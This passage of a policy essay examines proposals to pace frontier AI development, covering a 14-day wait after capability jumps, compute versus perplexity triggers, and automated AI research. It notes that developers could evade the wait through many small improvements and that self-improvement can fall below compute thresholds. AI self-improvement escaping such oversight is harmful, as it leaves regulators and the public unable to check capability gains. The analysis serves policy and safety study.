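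The 14-day offer may still be far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it inadequate. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks developers should stop altogether, assumes for the sake of argument that a runaway process would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is long enough for some safety research, but the delay would depend on every leading company obeying the rule.

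Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model from November to at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Alice benefits more from the pause on releases, and Bea benefits more from the other two steps. Under the waiting rule, a company can still release a model to millions of people during the 14 days.

### Whether the triggers are amounts of compute

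None of the five principles, as Parekh describes them, takes effect at a particular number of FLOP. A law could use compute to define which companies are near the frontier, and it could easily link the start of a training run to the total compute planned for it. But the waiting period begins when a finished model turns out to be significantly more capable than earlier ones.

Parekh reports that Amodei praised a new measure from OpenAI based on perplexity, which ordinarily means how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as extra compute does, so the measure reflects algorithmic improvements that a FLOP count misses. But it is a poor guide to what a model gains from later training or from thinking longer before it answers.

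A developer might also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant. If each new model were 8 per cent better than the last by some agreed measure, the tenth would be more than twice as good as the starting point. Officials could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed the full wait.

Amodei's plan would control hardware to hold back China, and use capability measures and inspectors to slow American companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act.

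#### Why a training threshold misses self-improvement

A training threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The danger in self-improvement comes from what a company does with the model afterwards. The company's agents write code, run experiments and search for better training methods, which uses inference compute and many small training runs. If Kumar and Manning are right, most of a developer's compute already goes to things other than training released models, and much of that compute could go to automated research without bringing any single model closer to a threshold.

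The better AI becomes at improving itself, the fewer of the resulting models a compute threshold covers. Suppose a company's AI agents find a training method ten times as efficient. A model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations now takes 3 × 10^25 and falls below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 would still cover this model, but not its equivalent after another tenfold improvement.

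Alice, like Bea, has a reason to care. Anthropic lists automated research as a risk mainly because it could speed up other risks, so Alice might fear that a new way to attack computers will arrive before anyone has fixed the old weaknesses. But she could reasonably wait for the release as long as the company keeps the model secure. If Bea is right, the next generation may already be under way by the time the model is released.

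A rule for automated research would need to define which work it covers. During its own waiting period, Anthropic can't use a new model to make future models more capable, but can use it to make them safer. Both kinds of work can run on the same chips, and sometimes the same experiment serves both. Counting operations can't distinguish them, so Bea would need evaluators inside the company who can read the agents' instructions and see what the experiments are for.
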